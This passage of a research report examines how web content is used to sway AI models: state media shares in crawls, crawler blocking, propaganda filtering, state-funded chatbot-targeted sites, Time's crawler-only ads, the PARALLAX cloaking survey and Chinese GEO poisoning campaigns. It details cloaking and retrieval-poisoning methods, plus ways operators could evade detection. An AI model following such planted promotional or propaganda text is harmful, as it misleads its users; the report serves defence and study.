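|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

State media made up 0.2% to 0.6% of English pages, 1.0% of Russian pages and 0.2% of Chinese pages. The Chinese figure is far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found, probably in part because Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own sites but not copies elsewhere.

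The controlled outlets take different sides. They include the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Radio Free Asia, so the 10.4% for Uyghur does not measure Chinese propaganda.

These shares support Graf and colleagues' expectation that smaller languages are easier targets. A government could publish enough articles in Belarusian to outnumber independent accounts of an event, whereas the same number of English articles would hardly be noticeable. The audience would be much smaller, but a government trying to influence its own minority or a neighbouring country may accept that.

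Li and colleagues also tested retrieval by giving four models state media articles to read before answering questions about disputed territories. The articles moved the answers towards the publishing country's claims, and English articles had the strongest effect. Compared with no retrieval, agreement with Wikipedia fell in 8 of 16 settings and rose in 2. A state can therefore influence answers about a border through English articles written for foreigners, even if those articles are a tiny share of English training data.

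### Reliable sites restrict crawlers more often

In English web crawls, the share of state media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, mostly because independent public media shrank. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all pages. Multiplying these shares shows that controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all pages, while independent public media fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%.

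Much of that fall came after mid-2024, and Li and colleagues attribute it to publishers opting out of crawling. They apply 2025 labels to every year, including for American broadcasters that the source database previously classed as independent. With 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%.

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that reputable news sites disallow AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. They compared 3,369 reputable sites with 710 misinformation sites, using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of news outlets. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so had been 23% in September 2023.

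In May 2025, about 48% of the reputable sites with a robots.txt file disallowed CCBot, compared with 3% of the misinformation sites. Misinformation sites made up 17% of the working sites in the sample, but if CCBot obeyed every robots.txt file, they would make up about 27% of the sites it could still crawl. This estimate counts sites, not pages, and the 17% share depends on how the researchers chose their sample.

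The two groups were much closer in actual blocking. When the researchers requested homepages under ClaudeBot's name, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused. For Anthropic-AI, another crawler name, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. Misinformation sites are therefore more open in their published rules but not always in practice. Some of the refusals may have been aimed at impostors, since the requests did not come from Anthropic.

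This test cannot measure how many sites cloak, because it counted refused requests, and a cloaking site answers the request. The researchers also did not examine any company's training data. AI companies can offset the imbalance by licensing news or giving unreliable sites less weight.

### How TildeOpen's builders filtered propaganda

Some developers remove propaganda from their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that the Latvian company Tilde built for 34 European languages. The developers first discarded pages from domains linked to propaganda and disinformation, many of which European authorities have banned. The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strongly pro-Russian material.

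They then sorted the Russian text into 200 clusters using latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents, such as "troops", "front" and "missile". They removed the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which made up about 5% of Russian documents.

Unlike a blocklist, removing whole topics can catch propaganda that has spread to unknown sites. It would also catch an article about the war that a site served only to crawlers, because it filters by text rather than publisher.

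The filter cannot distinguish an honest article about the war from a false one, so it would remove independent Russian-language journalism along with the propaganda. The model would then have to rely on other languages or on retrieval for these subjects, and the Latvian study found the most hostile sources in Russian-language retrieval. The five benchmarks that Bergmanis and colleagues report cover grammar, reading comprehension, knowledge and reasoning, so they do not show whether the filter made the model's political answers more accurate.

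Few developers of general-purpose models could accept such a broad filter for English. A developer could remove every article about mattresses with little harm to a model's general abilities, but would have to do the same for every other product that advertisers might promote.

### State-funded content in official filings

According to several news reports, Israel has paid for websites meant to influence chatbots. American law requires people who lobby or campaign for foreign governments to register with the Justice Department and file their contracts and published material, so readers can check parts of these reports.

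The clearest evidence concerns Clock Tower X, a company owned by Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Donald Trump. In its 2025 contract, the company promised "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", according to Poulson's *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*. This work was part of a broader campaign. At least 80% of the content was for young audiences on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube, according to Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025).

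A June 2026 filing by Clock Tower X (2026) lists the advertising company Havas Media Network as its foreign client and confirms that there is a formal written contract. The U.S. Department of Justice filing index lists the client as the State of Israel, acting through Havas Media Germany. These records support the reports about who was paying.

The filings confirm less about the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website that looks like an American think tank. The Justice Department's foreign-agent unit received a copy of its *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026) on 7 August 2026, so somebody declared the site's material as work for a foreign client. The goal stated in the registration, as quoted by Gizmodo, was to "educate the U.S. public" about Israel, wording that does not mention chatbots.

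The claim that the site targets language models comes from other evidence. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reports that the advertising firm Piro runs the site and that its articles appear to be written for language models. The site had an llms.txt file, and Piro sells a service for getting clients' stories into AI answers. This makes the aim plausible, but Piro's filing does not state it as plainly as Parscale's contract does. Reports differ on the price. Responsible Statecraft gives $900,000, while Antipov (2026), in *Чат-ботам готовят «нужную» картину мира*, puts two orders at $1 million in total.

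Neither campaign has a proven effect on training. Antipov reports that Common Crawl captured pages from Clock Tower X's ten sites 912 times between January and June 2026, but does not say who made the count. If there were six crawls, each captured about 15 pages per site, well below the average of 65 per domain.

According to Antipov, the Hanover Institute published 124 reports in nine days, totaling more than 560,000 words, or roughly 750,000 tokens. The lowest dose in Graf and colleagues' brand experiment, scaled to a training mix the size of Dolma 3's, would be almost 80 times as much. There is also already a vast amount of English text about Israel and Gaza.

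Retrieval is a more realistic route for both. Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini cited Clock Tower X's sites in individual tests, according to Antipov. ChatGPT's search also found several Hanover reports, but it warned the user about the dispute over the site's origin and funding.

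## Time magazine's ads for AI agents and a survey of what sites serve to AI crawlers

On 28 July 2026, Time magazine began running advertisements on pages that it sends only to AI systems. Time labels the ads as sponsored and discusses them openly. They are the clearest known case of a company selling text that is shown only to crawlers. Researchers who surveyed 4,705 popular websites in October found almost nothing else like it.

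### What Time sells

To serve ads to AI agents, Time first needed a separate version of its website. According to Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*, it began converting its pages in June to markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and tables. Markdown pages leave out the design and images. Digiday quotes an estimate that this cuts the number of tokens an AI system has to read by about 90% on average. Mobian, an advertising technology company, produces both the pages and the ads.

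The first buyers were Ally Bank, an American online bank, and the Project Management Institute, a professional association. Time sells one ad per page at an undisclosed premium price. Advertisers can choose pages by subject, date or franchise, such as the Time100 lists, whose publication attracts a surge of crawlers. Mobian drafts each ad from the client's brief and turns it into a PDF for the client's staff to read and approve.

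The markdown version of Time's *Zoë Kravitz* (2022), a short entry about the actress, carries the Ally ad directly below the headline. The ad opens with a notice that it is sponsored content from Ally. It then gives a definition of Ally, two tables of facts, a list of slogans, and seven questions with answers. One question is "What bank is best for everyday spending and saving?" The answer lists what a good bank offers and says that Ally focuses on that. The ad then repeats all seven answers in structured data, a format designed for software. The same ad appears in Time's *Coursera* (2021) and *Corporate* (2026), so Time is adding it to old pages as well as new ones.

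Mobian's chief executive, Jonah Goodhart, argues that changing what ChatGPT says about a brand could influence everyone who asks, whereas persuading one person influences only that person. In Marketing Brew's *Some companies are using ads to influence AI agents*, Time's chief operating officer, Mark Howard, says the aim is to get brand facts into the "knowledge layer of the AI". That phrase could mean either training data or a search index, and the difference matters a great deal to an advertiser.

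To measure the ad's performance, Mobian asks AI search engines the questions from the ad and scores the answers for visibility, favourability and accuracy over time. Rising scores would not prove that the ad worked, because Ally also advertises elsewhere and the search engines keep changing. Mobian would need to compare Ally with similar banks that had not bought ads, or leave some of Ally's questions out of the ad and see whether only the answers to the included questions improved.

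Time also counts crawler visits to the pages, but the count may be inflated because Mobian's system assigns a new impression number to every request, including requests from outsiders who imitate a crawler. Fast Company Middle East's *The next ad market may be built for machines* points out that an advertiser pays for the chance that an assistant will use the text, with no guaranteed placement.

The format appears to be in demand. Time had held more than 30 meetings with interested brands by late October, according to Le Fil IA's *Pourquoi les éditeurs ajoutent des publicités invisibles destinées aux agents IA* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article in The Information. A rival company, Oasy, offers other publishers software that inserts advertisers' messages for bots and hides them from people.

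### How Time defends the ads

Perplexity, which licenses Time's journalism, called the ads deceptive. Howard replied in The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026) that the ads were "the most transparent and cleanest way" to give a crawler the information. He said Time had shown Perplexity the markdown page and the ordinary page side by side. He also said Perplexity's crawlers had not slowed down since.

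Time labels the ads, although no rule requires it to. But the label informs the AI company, not the people whose answers the ad might influence. Time's human readers can't see the ad, and a chatbot's user learns about the sponsorship only if the chatbot mentions it.

Howard and Goodhart also argue that AI agents already receive ads when they fetch publishers' pages. This is mostly wrong for ordinary display ads, since Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in the archived pages they checked. Sponsored articles are a better comparison, but people can read those too.

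### Which crawlers received the ads

Early press coverage did not explain how Time decided who got the ads. Kin Lane, who writes about web interfaces, requested the same pages under different crawlers' names. The results, which Lane (2026) published in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, were these:

| Name in the request | What came back |
|---|---|
| GPTBot, ClaudeBot (training) | Markdown, with an ad on about a quarter of pages |
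| OAI-SearchBot, PerplexityBot (search) | The same |
| ChatGPT-User, Claude-User (fetching for a user) | The same |
| Googlebot, Bingbot | The ordinary page |
| CCBot, Meta's crawler | A refusal |

Time therefore sends the ads to both training crawlers and answer fetchers, while Google's search crawler gets the same page as human visitors. Lane adds that Google-Extended gets the ordinary page, but no crawler uses that name.

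Lane's first results were different. When he used the command-line program curl to send requests under the names GPTBot, ChatGPT-User and Claude-User, Time refused them, and he based a theory about Time's strategy on those refusals. When he sent the same names from a Python program, all three received the markdown pages and the ads. He concluded that Time's servers checked the connection fingerprint as well as the name, and refused requests that claimed to come from a known crawler but looked like curl.

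The same problem probably explains the refusals in a second test two days later. *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In* (Schmalbach, 2026) reported that Time served markdown to ClaudeBot and PerplexityBot but refused GPTBot and ChatGPT-User. These refusals match Lane's first attempt. The Register also reproduced the main finding with imitation crawlers, according to MarTech's *Time's AI-only ads may be marketing's next frontier*. None of these testers could send a request from OpenAI's or Anthropic's network, but Perplexity's complaint and Howard's interviews leave little doubt that real crawlers get the ads.

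Time's published policy doesn't match what its servers do. Its llms.txt file allows four companies, including OpenAI and Perplexity, and disallows everyone else, yet Anthropic's crawlers receive both pages and ads. An AI company that relied on the file would not learn about the ads.

Lane found that on pages with an ad, the ad took up between 41% and 70% of the text the crawler received. Schmalbach found ads on list and section pages but none on the health article he tested. The markdown copy of *Growing TIME's AI Coverage*, a staff memo that TIME (2026) published in August, has no ad below its headline either.

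The size of these ads could make them less likely to get into training data, because a quality filter would be judging a page that is mostly about a bank. Deduplication is a bigger obstacle, because the Ally ad is the same on every page except for its impression number. A pipeline like Dolma 3's might keep only a few copies from thousands of pages.

### How the sponsorship label can get lost

AI search systems often split long pages into passages, index each passage separately, and give the model only those that best match the question. Lane points out that a label at the top of the ad stays with the first passage.

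Suppose a system splits the Ally ad into 200-word passages, starting from the label, and a user asks which banks pay wages early. The ad's answer to "Which banks offer early direct deposit?" begins about 650 words after the label, in the fourth passage. If the model receives only that passage, it gets a claim about Ally from time.com with no sign that Ally paid for it. The structured data at the end of the ad repeats the claim, also without a label.

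Time has since made the labelling a little stronger. Marketing Brew describes a notice at the end of the ad, and a later copy of a page about the Time100 Next list has `sponsored="true"` added to the marker that opens the ad. Neither change labels the passages in the middle. Naming Ally as the sponsor in each of the seven answers would solve most of the problem, though it might make an assistant less likely to use them.

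The label is more likely to stay with the text during training, because models usually train on longer passages. But a trained model can still repeat the claim without the label.

The markers make the ads easy for AI companies to remove. Mobian puts one at the start of each ad and another at the end, so a company could delete everything between them with a simple search. No AI company has said that it does this. Howard defends the ads by pointing to their openness, but that openness will make them worthless if AI companies start deleting them.

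### Whether the ads have influenced a model

No public evidence shows that a model has trained on the ads or changed an answer because of them. There has been little time for training to have an effect. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 five days before the ads began, and developers of later models have not said whether they used these pages.

Howard thinks that AI systems are storing the ads. He told The Media Copilot that some Time articles receive more visits from AI answers than they have citations in those answers, which should be impossible if every visitor clicked on a citation. He infers that the models keep what they collect and use it later. But a search engine's index would also keep a copy of the page, without any training. The gap could equally come from an incomplete count of citations, and the count is probably incomplete because nobody outside the AI companies can see every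 answer.

A third-party archive of news pages holds copies of the Kravitz and Coursera pages that include the Ally ad. This does not show that anyone has trained a model on the archive.

A rough calculation suggests that the ads would have little effect on models trained on them. The Project Management Institute's ad is about 20KB long, or roughly 5,000 tokens at the ratio Schmalbach recorded for a markdown page. Matching the lowest dose in Graf and colleagues' brand experiment would take about 12,000 copies of the ad in a training mix the size of Dolma 3's. Even if Time has enough pages to carry that many copies and deduplication removes none of them, that dose had little effect on the largest model in the experiment after tuning.

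The ads have a better chance of working through retrieval. In *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), the security company SPLX tested a site that sent AI tools an inflated version of a fictional candidate's résumé. This raised her score in OpenAI's Atlas browser from 26 to 88 out of 100. The test used one invented job with five candidates, so it shows that cloaking can change an answer but not how often it would.

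### How the PARALLAX survey compared pages

Lane's method works for one website. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) built a system called PARALLAX to look for the same thing across thousands. It requests each page under 15 names, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot, and three more times as the Chrome browser. All 18 requests use the same network address and connection fingerprint, so any consistent difference in the responses must come from the declared name.

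Two of the Chrome requests come at the beginning and end of the series, which takes about a minute. They show how much the page changes by itself. If B1 and B2 are these browser copies and C is the crawler's copy, the first measure is

Δ = min(d(B1, C), d(B2, C)) − d(B1, B2)

Here d is the share of five-word sequences that appear in only one of the two copies. The measure is good at finding text that a site has removed or replaced.

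The second measure finds added text. It counts the words in sentences that appear in the crawler's copy but in neither browser copy, then subtracts the amount of text that normally appears in one browser copy but not the other. On the mattress maker's page, with a changing 20-word review and a 30-word paragraph shown only to the crawler, the excess would be 50 − 20 = 30 words.

The system flags a page if the excess is above a threshold, which ranged from 8 words for stable pages to 16 for some changeable ones. The planted paragraph would exceed either threshold, as would a 50-word paragraph added to a 1,000-word article. The search-cloaking detectors Dagger and Cloaker Catcher would have missed the 50-word addition.

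Chen and colleagues used the third Chrome request to set the thresholds. It comes at a random point among the crawler requests, so on a site that treats all visitors alike, its copy should differ from the other browser copies as much as a crawler's copy does. Using half of the sites, they chose thresholds that would flag this extra browser copy on no more than 1% of sites. When they checked the thresholds on the other half, the copy was flagged on 0.9% of sites.

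Without this calibration, nearly all of the apparent cloaking would have been ordinary change. A plain comparison of texts found differences on 7.7% to 8.9% of sites when pages were requested under AI crawlers' names, but it also found differences between two browser copies on 7.2% of sites.

To test what the system might miss, the team built 1,480 pages from 40 real articles and altered most of them for AI crawlers only. PARALLAX detected 97% of the alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered pages. It found all the planted text addressed to AI systems, including text hidden in code comments. It did worst on small deletions, detecting 42% of them. When it had only one browser copy to compare against, it detected 77% of all alterations.

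### Many refusals and very little hidden text

Chen and colleagues started with the 10,000 most popular domains in October 2026. After excluding those that did not return a page to Chrome, and merging domains that belonged to the same site, they had 4,705 sites. The table shows how many refused or altered a page for each name:

| Declared name | Refused | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome again (control) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
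| An unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| GPTBot | 26.2% | 4.3% |
| ClaudeBot | 27.8% | 4.1% |
| CCBot | 25.3% | 3.9% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |

Between 18% and 28% of sites refused requests made under each of the eight AI names. Cloudflare and Akamai, two companies that deliver and protect web traffic, served about half of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals. In a separate sample of less popular sites, about a fifth refused requests made under the training crawlers' names.

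Sites probably refuse real crawlers less often than imitations. The researchers asked Anthropic's own Claude-User to fetch 180 pages that sites had refused to serve to their imitation of it, and it received 77% of them. The sites had mostly refused the imitation because they couldn't verify that it was Claude-User. But Claude-User fetches pages for users, while ClaudeBot collects training data, which many site owners specifically object to, so ClaudeBot might not receive as many pages.

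Most alterations had nothing to do with AI. Sites typically sent a shorter page to anything that wasn't a browser. They altered pages for the AI crawlers only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points more often than for the unknown bot.

The researchers then read the text that only AI crawlers had received and found four sites that used it to address AI systems. Two served documentation for coding agents, and one introduced its documentation to AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, included a bank's sponsored copy on all three sampled pages. Chen and colleagues don't name this publisher but say the finding matches Schmalbach's report, so the publisher is almost certainly Time.

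Four of the 4,705 sites, or about one in 1,200, sent this kind of text, and only one of the four was selling anything. This is good evidence that popular websites rarely send such text to anyone who uses a crawler's name. It is weaker evidence about small shops and propaganda sites, which are less likely to be among the most popular domains. The researchers also had to recognise text as written for AI. A reviewer might have taken an ordinary paragraph praising a mattress for a harmless difference, because it does not address an AI system.

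Sites that want to influence AI systems mostly do so openly. The researchers searched pages for a list of phrases used to address AI and found matches on 77 sites, 76 of which also showed the matching text to browsers. About 70 sites used their llms.txt files to tell models how to describe them, which sources to prefer or which products to recommend. When the researchers gave six open models these files, 56.9% of answers followed the instructions, compared with 50.0% when the researchers removed the instructions. An advertiser can therefore slightly influence answers through retrieval without cloaking.

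### The conflicting results for CCBot

Lane reported in August that Time refused CCBot, but Chen and colleagues found in October that Time served its ad pages to all eight AI bot names they tried, including CCBot. The disagreement matters because any ads served to CCBot can reach every dataset built from Common Crawl.

One likely explanation is the software. Lane mentions repeating his test in Python only for the three names that curl had wrongly shown as refused, so curl may also have caused the refusal of CCBot. PARALLAX imitated Chrome's connection fingerprint for every name, so it may have passed a check that Lane's request failed.

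Time could also have changed its policy between the two tests. It has blocked bots by default since May 2026, with exceptions for about 70, according to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*. It can add a crawler to the exceptions at any time.

Neither test shows what Time sends to the real CCBot, because both used imitations of it. Common Crawl's archive could show this, since anyone can search its copies of Time's pages from August 2026 onwards for Mobian's marker.

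### A detector for dataset builders

A company that runs its own crawler can improve on PARALLAX, because it already has the copy that the site sent to the real crawler. It only needs browser copies to compare it with. A practical system could work like this:

1. Choose a few pages from each domain at random, without telling anyone which.
2. Fetch each page in a browser shortly before and after the crawler's visit, from home or office connections that do not appear on any published list of crawler addresses.
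3. Measure the differences as PARALLAX does, with a third browser copy on a small share of pages to set the thresholds.
4. Check flagged pages again a few days later.
5. For a site that fails again, fetch browser copies of its other pages and train only on sentences that appear in both versions.

The repeat check in the fourth step removes most false alarms. Chen and colleagues rechecked 41 pages where they had wrongly flagged the extra browser copy, and flagged only five again. By contrast, 90% of the alterations for AI names recurred.

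The fifth step avoids having to decide whether each difference is dishonest, which proved difficult. A small language model flagged text on 177 sites as suspicious, but most of it was block notices and sign-in prompts, and only four sites remained after people read it. At the same rate, the 33.1 million domains in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl would produce about 1.2 million flagged sites. Keeping only the shared sentences would remove the mattress maker's paragraph without anybody reading it. It would also remove some honest text, such as a review that changes with every visit, but a dataset builder can do without that text.

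How many pages to check depends on how widely a site cloaks. If a site alters a share f of its pages and the detector finds 97% of alterations, checking k random pages catches the site with probability

1 − (1 − 0.97f)^k

The table applies this to a crawl of 33.1 million domains and 2.14 billion pages, with two browser fetches for each page checked:

| Pages checked per domain | Site alters every page | Site alters a quarter | Site alters 1% | Extra requests |
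|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 24% | 1% | 66 million (3%) |
| 3 | almost 100% | 57% | 3% | 199 million (9%) |
| 10 | almost 100% | 94% | 9% | 662 million (31%) |

Checking three of Time's pages would probably reveal the ads, and checking ten almost certainly would, since about a quarter of the pages Lane tested had them. Checks this small would usually miss a mattress maker that altered one page in a hundred. A dataset builder could improve the odds of catching manipulation by checking more pages about products, elections and wars, where it is most likely.

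The third row is expensive, but a large company could afford the second. If every page were as big as Time's ordinary one, about 300KB, 199 million fetches would transfer 60 terabytes. At an assumed $3 per gigabyte for home connections, that would cost about $180,000. Fetching one browser copy of every page on suspect sites would add about 84 million requests, if 3.9% of domains were suspect and each had 65 pages in the crawl. Comparing the copies takes little processor time. Chen and colleagues needed about two hours of it for almost 20,000 pages, with 15 crawler copies of each.

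People who build datasets from Common Crawl can't time their browser copies of pages to match its crawl. Common Crawl is in a much better position to make the copies itself during the crawl and publish the results with the archive.

### Signed requests from crawlers

Chen and colleagues recommend that crawlers prove their identity with a cryptographic signature. WorkOS's *TIME serves bots a different website* (2026) explains how the leading proposal, Web Bot Auth, works. The crawler's operator creates a matching pair of private and public keys and publishes the public key on its website. The crawler signs each request with the private key, and the signature covers the name of the site the crawler is visiting and an expiry time. The site then checks the signature against the public key.

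Signatures would help honest crawlers get past the kinds of refusals the survey found. Unlike lists of IP addresses, they work from any network. The operator has to keep its private key secret, because anyone who stole it could pass as the crawler. Cloudflare already accepts signed requests from several agents that act for users, including ChatGPT agent.

Crawler signatures don't guarantee that a crawler gets the same page as a person, and they could make cloaking harder to find. Lane and Schmalbach saw Time's ads because Time's servers accepted their imitations of AI crawlers. A publisher that charged advertisers per impression would have good reason to show ads only to crawlers with valid signatures, so that advertisers didn't pay for fake visits. Outside testers would then get the ordinary page or be refused.

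An AI company could prevent this by giving an independent auditor a separate, short-lived signing key, published in the same place as the crawler's. The auditor could then send signed requests that sites would accept as the company's, and compare the responses with those to unsigned browser requests. A site that also checked network addresses could still tell the auditor from the crawler, unless the company let the auditor use its network.

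### What these methods would still miss

The most serious gap in the public evidence is that it doesn't measure cloaking reserved for verified crawlers. If the mattress maker adds its paragraph only for requests from OpenAI's published addresses, PARALLAX receives the ordinary page whichever crawler name it uses. Chen and colleagues accept that their figures for altered pages are lower limits for this reason. Their test with the real Claude-User doesn't fill the gap, because they recorded only whether it received a page, not whether the text was the same. Only a company that compares its own crawler's copies with the ordinary pages, or lets an auditor do so, can measure how common this cloaking is.

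Even then, a cautious site operator could detect the check. On a page that nobody normally visits, a browser that arrives seconds after GPTBot looks suspicious, and the operator could send it the altered paragraph too, so that the copies match. Visiting with the browser before the crawler arrives, or varying the delay between the two visits, would make the check harder to detect.

The comparison also misses text that a site sends to everyone and then deletes with a script in people's browsers. PARALLAX ran most of its comparisons without executing scripts, so both copies would contain the text. A dataset builder can catch this by loading the comparison copies in a full browser, but would have to set new thresholds because many legitimate pages also load text with scripts.

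A crawler can avoid much of this cloaking by not identifying itself. The one that Silvers attributes to Alibaba's Qwen identifies itself as Chrome and gives Google as the referring site, so a site that checks only the user-agent string would send it the page meant for people. But a crawler that hides its identity also evades the rules of site owners who don't want their pages used for training. Occasional anonymous checks are easier to justify than an anonymous crawl, but they too may need legal protection, because New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 that would require bots to disclose their identity and purpose, according to WorkOS. Fetching a page as a browser helps detect cloaking only if the site doesn't know who is requesting it.

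## Costs, returns and scale compared with paid placement in AI answers

In China, an advertiser can pay an agency to get chatbots to recommend a product, without cloaking web pages or waiting for a new model. These agencies sell generative engine optimization (GEO) services, which publish promotional articles for AI assistants to find when they search the web. The mattress maker would have to weigh this option against planting text in training data.

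### The Apollo-9 test

On 15 March 2026, the annual consumer rights programme on China's state broadcaster showed the results of a test. An industry insider had made up a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, with a "quantum entanglement" sensor and an absurdly long battery life. He used Liqing, a program sold openly online, to write and publish more than ten articles about it, including reviews by imaginary customers and experts.

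Accounts differ slightly on how quickly AI models began recommending the wristband. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reported that two mainstream models were recommending it within hours. The business publication Caixin Global says it took days. According to China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media, one chatbot recommended it within hours and several did so three days later.

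A reporter had already done much the same with a smart cup whose name sounds like the Chinese for "all fake". Several chatbots recommended the cup within hours, and their answers included invented shop prices, according to *GEO“口碑”两极 AI搜索遭遇信任危机*, a February 2026 report in the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报.

These demonstrations used one product each. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) ran a larger test with 225 real products and 12 models. They saved web pages from search results, replaced a real product with a fake one in some of them, and asked the models for recommendations. The models recommended the fake product up to 27% of the time when one page was altered, and up to 73.8% of the time when all of the top three were. Altering pages worked better for products the models had little information about.

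### What the service costs and what it delivers

Three months of a GEO service cost between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan ($520 to $4,765), according to China Media Project. One provider told a broadcaster that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and could guarantee a place in the top three on any AI platform. Caixin Global reports that vendors charge listed companies about 50,000 yuan a quarter to try to shape what chatbots tell investors about the companies' earnings.

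A low-quality promotional article costs between ten and a few dozen yuan, according to *生成式引擎优化（GEO）是什么* (宋 and 王, 2026), an explainer by two business journalists.

The best evidence about results comes from Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*. They paid a GEO vendor to promote a fictitious company, then used the two accounts that published the articles to find 1,985 accounts that worked in the same way on three Chinese content platforms. These accounts had published an estimated 466,357 paid articles. They looked like news outlets or experts, but the median one on Bilibili, the main platform in the study, had nine followers. Almost all the articles about lesser-known clients advertised ordinary goods and services, such as skincare and liver tablets.

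Between June 2024 and September 2026, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles that named one client, a bicycle maker. Many of them described "one king and four queens" among bicycle makers, with the client as king. When the researchers asked Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, to rank road-bike brands, it repeated this hierarchy in two of three answers. If each article cost 30 yuan, the campaign would have cost about 35,600 yuan, or less than 1,300 yuan a month.

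Other clients did less well. The researchers asked eight assistants about 14 clients' product categories and found that 52% of answers named the client, compared with 68% for the leading brand in the category. The rate was at least 79% in five categories and at most 17% in four others, including cat food and air conditioners. Clients that published more articles were not named more often, though 14 clients are too few to rule out a connection.

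This doesn't show how many of those mentions the articles caused, because nobody knows how often the assistants would have named the clients without them. In a separate pilot test, the client appeared in 59% of answers where at least one cited page mentioned it, and in 15% of the rest. That difference is consistent with the articles having an effect, but genuine coverage of a brand would produce the same pattern.

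### Why the speed points to retrieval

The models had finished training before anybody wrote about the Apollo-9, and its name was new, so the chatbots must have read the articles while answering.

The correction was fast too. According to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026), some users still got the recommendation a day after the broadcast, but most chatbots were already responding that the wristband did not exist. An assistant can correct its answer as soon as its search returns news reports about the hoax, or its developer can block the hoax articles. Both are much easier than removing a claim from a model's weights.

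Chinese coverage often uses the word "poisoning" both for corrupting a model's training data and for planting articles that an assistant finds in a search, which causes confusion. Caixin Global supports its warning about GEO with the finding that 250 documents can poison a model, but that number comes from Souly and colleagues' experiments with backdoors in training data and has no bearing on how many articles an assistant must find in a search. Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, told 北京青年报 (*一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈*, 2026) that GEO mostly gives the AI a doctored reference room and does not brainwash it.

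GEO articles are ordinary public pages, so training crawlers may also collect them. A company that buys GEO for its immediate effect may therefore also influence later models at no extra cost. Text shown only to crawlers could also influence later models for the mattress maker, while hiding the claim from customers.

### The regulators' response

China had no rules specifically about GEO in March 2026. In April the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, began a campaign against AI misuse, including data poisoning. The regulator acted against more than 26,000 accounts in the first phase, according to 中国网信网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). That total covers every kind of AI misuse. Tang and colleagues report that a later bulletin named malicious GEO marketing as a form of data poisoning.

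Local authorities have also fined companies:

- In June a Beijing GEO vendor received a fine of 50,000 yuan for advertising itself with worthless awards and invented statistics, as reported by 杨 (2026), in *虚假宣传GEO服务，自己制作牌匾送自己，百付科技被市监部门罚款5万元*. It had spread the statistics across several media sites to improve its own place in AI answers.
- In July a shell company that posed as a research institute and made up brand rankings received a fine of 1.3 million yuan, according to 卢 (2026), in *皮包公司"冒充"研究院"编造品牌榜单被罚130万元*.
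- In October a small Shenzhen vendor received a fine of 50,000 yuan for mass-producing false rankings aimed at AI models, according to IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026).

Vendors can easily cover the smaller fines. Inspectors found that the Beijing vendor had served 27 companies. If each had paid for the cheapest three-month package, the vendor would have taken in 97,200 yuan, almost twice the fine.

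Pentzek (2026), in *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*, describes voluntary industry standards from the same month on how vendors measure results, write contracts, set prices and avoid manipulation. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, announced on 17 October that its new search service would filter out GEO manipulation. 寻空 (2026), in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信*, points out that the announcement doesn't mean the filter can recognise every case of manipulation.

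So far the trade has changed its methods more than its size. The number of accounts in Tang and colleagues' network that published paid articles each month did not fall after the broadcast. But the share of articles with a ranking in the title, the format the broadcaster had exposed, dropped from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. Vendors also now advertise "source management" instead of promising to influence a model's answers.

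### How the methods compare

The table puts GEO beside search spam, *Time*'s ads for AI agents and text planted only for training crawlers:

| | Cost to the advertiser | Delay | Ways to measure the effect | How long it lasts | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search spam for pharmacies | 30–40% of each sale | About a day | Sales from each affiliate | Often weeks | Demotion, loss of bank accounts |
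| Chinese GEO services | 3,600–32,800 yuan for three months | Hours to days | Ask the chatbot before and after | While assistants keep finding the articles | Fines, search filters |
| *Time*'s ads | Undisclosed | Probably short for retrieval, months for training | Scores for AI answers, with no control group | While the page carries the ad, or longer if a model trains on it | AI companies delete the marked text |
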